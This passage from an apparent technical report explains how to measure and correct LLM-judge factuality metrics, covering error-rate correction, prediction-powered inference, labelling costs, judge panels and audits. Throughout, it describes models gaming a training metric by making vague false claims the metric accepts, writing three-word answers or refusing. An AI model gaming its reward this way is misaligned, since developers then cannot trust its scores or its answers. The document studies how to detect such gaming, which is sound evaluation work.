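Automatic judgments are much cheaper than human ones. *JudgeLM* (2023) reports spending about $4,000 on 100,000 GPT-4 judgments, or 4 cents each. Those were general judgments of answers, whereas a claim-checking metric makes dozens of model calls and searches per answer. A closer comparison is Meta's fast version of VeriScore, which scored an answer in under five seconds on 32 processors, or at most 160 processor-seconds. At an assumed rental price of $2 per processor-hour, that costs about 9 cents, not counting search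 fees. Scoring the 16,000 answers in Meta's training run would then cost about $1,400, compared with $64,000 for human checking at $4 each.

### Correcting a score for known errors

In the earlier example with 1,000 claims, the share of true claims was 70% both before and after training. The share the metric accepted rose from 68.55% to 79% because the model had replaced ordinary false claims with vague ones.

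If a developer knows how often the metric makes each kind of mistake, simple algebra recovers the true share. Let $\theta$ be the share of claims that are true and $q$ the share that the metric accepts. $Se$ (sensitivity) is the share of true claims it accepts, and $Sp$ (specificity) is the share of false claims it rejects, which is 1 minus the false-positive rate. The accepted claims consist of true claims accepted correctly and false claims accepted by mistake:

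$$q = Se\,\theta + (1 - Sp)(1 - \theta)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{q + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges. In the example it gives:

| | $q$ | $Se$ | $Sp$ | Estimated share of true claims |
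|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.6855 | 0.95 | 0.932 | 70% |
| After training, old error rates | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.932 | 82% |
| After training, error rates measured again | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.583 | 70% |

With the old error rates, the corrected figure of 82% is further from the truth than the uncorrected 79%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that a developer can measure the judge's error rates on a different set of texts, even one with a different share of correct answers. But this works only if the judge accepts the same share of correct answers and rejects the same share of incorrect ones on both sets. Training on a metric can break that condition by changing which kinds of false claims the model makes, so the developer has to measure the error rates again on the trained model's text.

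*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that reusing a judge's error rates across models can make a comparison worse. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but one LLM judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. Using separate error rates for each model put Gemma only 0.2 points behind, but the interval ran from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 points ahead.

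The judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. $Se + Sp - 1$ was only 0.09, and dividing by that number greatly magnified small errors. Fiedler also compared two different models instead of one model before and after training. But reused error rates also gave a misleading result on mathematics, where the judge was better. Gemma was 0.3 points more accurate there, but the shared correction put it 8.9 points behind, again with an interval that excluded zero.

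### Combining a few human labels with many automatic ones

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the average without estimating the two error rates. The metric scores a large number of claims, people check a small random sample, and the average difference between the human and automatic labels in the sample corrects the overall score. If $m$ is 1 when the metric accepts a claim and $h$ is 1 when a person does, the estimate from $N$ unlabelled and $n$ labelled claims is

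$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(h_j - m_j)$$

Suppose the metric accepts 79% of 10,000 claims from the trained model. People check another 300 claims, chosen at random, and accept 70% of them, while the metric accepts 79% of the same 300. The correction is therefore −9 points, and the estimated share of all claims that people would accept is 70%. If the developer had reused labels from before training, when the metric's score was about 1.5 points too low, the estimate would have been about 80%.

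A refined version, PPI++, gives the automatic scores less weight when they are less informative. If they are useless, it falls back on the average of the human labels. The table shows approximate 95% margins of error for the example, in percentage points, with 300 labelled claims and 10,000 scored ones:

| Method | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±5.2 | ±5.2 |
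| Correction with newly measured error rates | ±3.1 | ±7.1 |
| PPI++ | ±2.7 | ±4.2 |

After training, the error-rate correction is less precise than ignoring the metric and averaging the human labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested seven real judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels alone. A judge that is equally accurate on right and wrong answers would have to be more than about 85% accurate for the correction to do so.

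Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, expresses the benefit of PPI++ as an effective number of human labels:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 - \rho^2\left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of scored claims and $\rho$ is the correlation between the metric's labels and the human ones. Before training, $\rho^2$ is 0.76, and the 300 human labels combined with the metric give as much precision as about 1,130 human labels alone. After training, $\rho^2$ falls to 0.36 and the equivalent number falls to about 460. Metric gaming makes the score less accurate and reduces how much human work the metric saves. Arawjo's simulations suggest that a judge is worth using if $\rho^2$ is at least 0.4, and not worth using if it is below 0.2.

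Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove more generally that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of this kind can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. A factuality metric with search results may be more accurate than a model writing from memory, in which case it can save more labels.

PPI works only if the labelled claims are a random sample of the text being measured. Arawjo warns against also using those labels to adjust the judge, even informally by reading its mistakes and rewriting the prompt, because the judge's errors would then look rarer than they are. PPI also treats the human labels as correct. If people check only the claims a metric has extracted, PPI corrects the metric's verdicts but not its extraction mistakes.

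The correction is still needed when agreement is high. In one of Arawjo's simulations, a yes-or-no judge had a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, yet about 37% of statistical tests on its raw scores found a difference that did not exist, instead of the intended 5%. For rating scales, the risk of finding a false difference was highest at agreement of 0.80 to 0.90, likely because a judge with a consistent bias and little random error makes the false difference look more certain.

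### How many claims to check

The error rate on false claims is usually the harder one to measure, because a random sample contains fewer of them. If the metric rejects about 80% of false claims, the 95% margin of error on that rate is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{n_{\text{false}}}}$$

where $n_{\text{false}}$ is the number of false claims that people have labelled. The table assumes that 30% of claims are false and that checking each claim costs 10 cents:

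| False claims labelled | Margin of error | Claims to check | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±14 points | 100 | $10 |
| 100 | ±8 points | 333 | $33 |
| 300 | ±4.5 points | 1,000 | $100 |
| 1,000 | ±2.5 points | 3,333 | $333 |

Careful work would cost more than these estimates. The price of 10 cents per claim is for a fact-checker who reads about one subject and then checks a whole paragraph. Claims from the same paragraph also tend to be right or wrong together, so 1,000 claims from 48 paragraphs are less informative than 1,000 from different answers. Spreading the sample over more answers raises the price per claim, and having two people check each claim doubles it. But even at ten times the price in the table, checking 1,000 claims would cost $1,000, far less than the $64,000 for labelling all of Meta's training answers.

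Checking extra claims that the metric rejected, in order to find more false ones, would make the metric look better than it is, because the sample would contain too many of the false claims it caught and too few of those it missed. The developer would have to weight the claims to correct for this. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes versions of PPI that allow unequal sampling, for example by checking more of the items on which the automatic score is uncertain. Focusing on uncertain items could be inefficient after metric gaming, since a model may have learned to make false claims that the metric accepts with high confidence.

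Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each system in a comparison, which is the minimum for the statistics to work but too few for a precise result. In the example, 300 labels before training and 300 after give a combined PPI++ margin of about ±5 points on the change in accuracy. Reducing that to ±2 points would take about six times as many labels. Many of the differences between methods in Amatya and colleagues' comparison were smaller than five points.

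### Correcting the average does not correct the reward

These corrections help measure how accurate a model is, but they don't help train it to give better answers. The error-rate formula only shifts and stretches the scores, so the answers stay in the same order. In GRPO, the advantages would not change, and training would reinforce a vague false claim as much as before.

A developer has to change individual verdicts to change what the model learns, and human labels can show which verdicts to change. Without labels, a plausible correction can do harm. For example, LLM judges often favor long answers, so a developer might subtract points for length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that this helped when longer answers did not also get higher reference ratings, but hurt when they did. On a set of machine-written summaries, people also scored longer ones higher, and correcting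 for length made the judge worse at finding the best summaries.

### Other metrics and panels of judges

The cheapest way to check for gaming is to evaluate with a metric that was not used in training. This can reveal gains that appear only on the training metric, such as the gain from selecting BBC summaries by FactCC.

But a second metric can't reveal errors that both metrics make. If no search result contradicts a vague claim, two metrics that check for contradictions in the same results will both accept it. A metric that uses a different source of evidence is a better check than one that uses a different language model on the same pages. The developer also has to avoid choosing among many checkpoints by the second metric's score, because this favors checkpoints that the second metric overrates.

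A panel of judges has similar limits. Suppose three judges each accept 20% of false claims. If their mistakes are independent, all three accept a false claim only 0.8% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the rate is still 20%. Arawjo describes a case in which researchers combined several judges and checked them against human ratings, but still got a false result from the uncorrected scores.

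The best evidence for panels comes from Mahmoud and colleagues, whose panel exposed many false gains from the weak verifier. With the strong verifier, the panel preferred the original model's medical answers only when it judged without the training rubric. Removing the rubric changed the panel's preference in the same way in all four training runs. In the best run, on science questions with the strong verifier, the panel preferred the trained model on only 37.6% of prompts when judging without the rubric. A panel can therefore catch a verifier's mistakes, but it has to judge without the training rubric to catch what the rubric leaves out.

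### Stopping early

Early stopping limits the damage if quality rises and then falls, but the developer needs a way to tell when to stop. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the warning sign calculated from the model's own probabilities peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's reward.

That signal measures how well the model has learned the rubric, so it can't detect a fault in the rubric. With the strong verifier, the signal kept improving to the end, even though the answers had become worse overall. Early stopping also does little if the reward is poor from the start, as it was in *Better Call Reward*. A factuality metric has no rubric to put in the prompt, so a developer would have to adapt the method and test it again.

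### Counting claims and refusals

Reporting the number of claims and refusals alongside precision takes almost no extra work, because the metric has already extracted the claims. These counts would have immediately revealed FAITH's three-word biographies and KnowRL's refusals. The number of unsupported claims is also useful, because a longer answer can contain more errors even if its precision rises.

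Counts of claims and refusals do not show whether the kind of error has changed. In the 1,000-claim example, the model writes the same number of claims before and after training and never refuses to answer. Counts also do not identify claims that are true but irrelevant, such as the facts about immigration law in the answer about Leon Wildes.

### Auditing what the metric accepts

People can find errors that all the available metrics share, and checking the highest-scoring answers is the most useful way to look for them. Raters rejected many of Roit and colleagues' final summaries that the NLI model had accepted. In the 1,000-claim example, an audit of 100 accepted claims would find about three false ones before training and sixteen after, nearly all of them vague. That is enough to show that something has changed and which kind of claim is responsible. An audit of accepted claims cannot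 estimate overall accuracy by itself, so the developer still needs a random sample.

Auditors who read only the evidence a metric retrieved, as VeriScore's annotators did, can make the same mistakes as the metric. They have to look for evidence themselves to find what the search missed. They also need to read whole answers, because a list of true claims doesn't show what the answer left out. At the $8 per assessment paid in the medical study, reviewing 100 answers once would cost $800, and more specialized platforms charge considerably more, according to the study.
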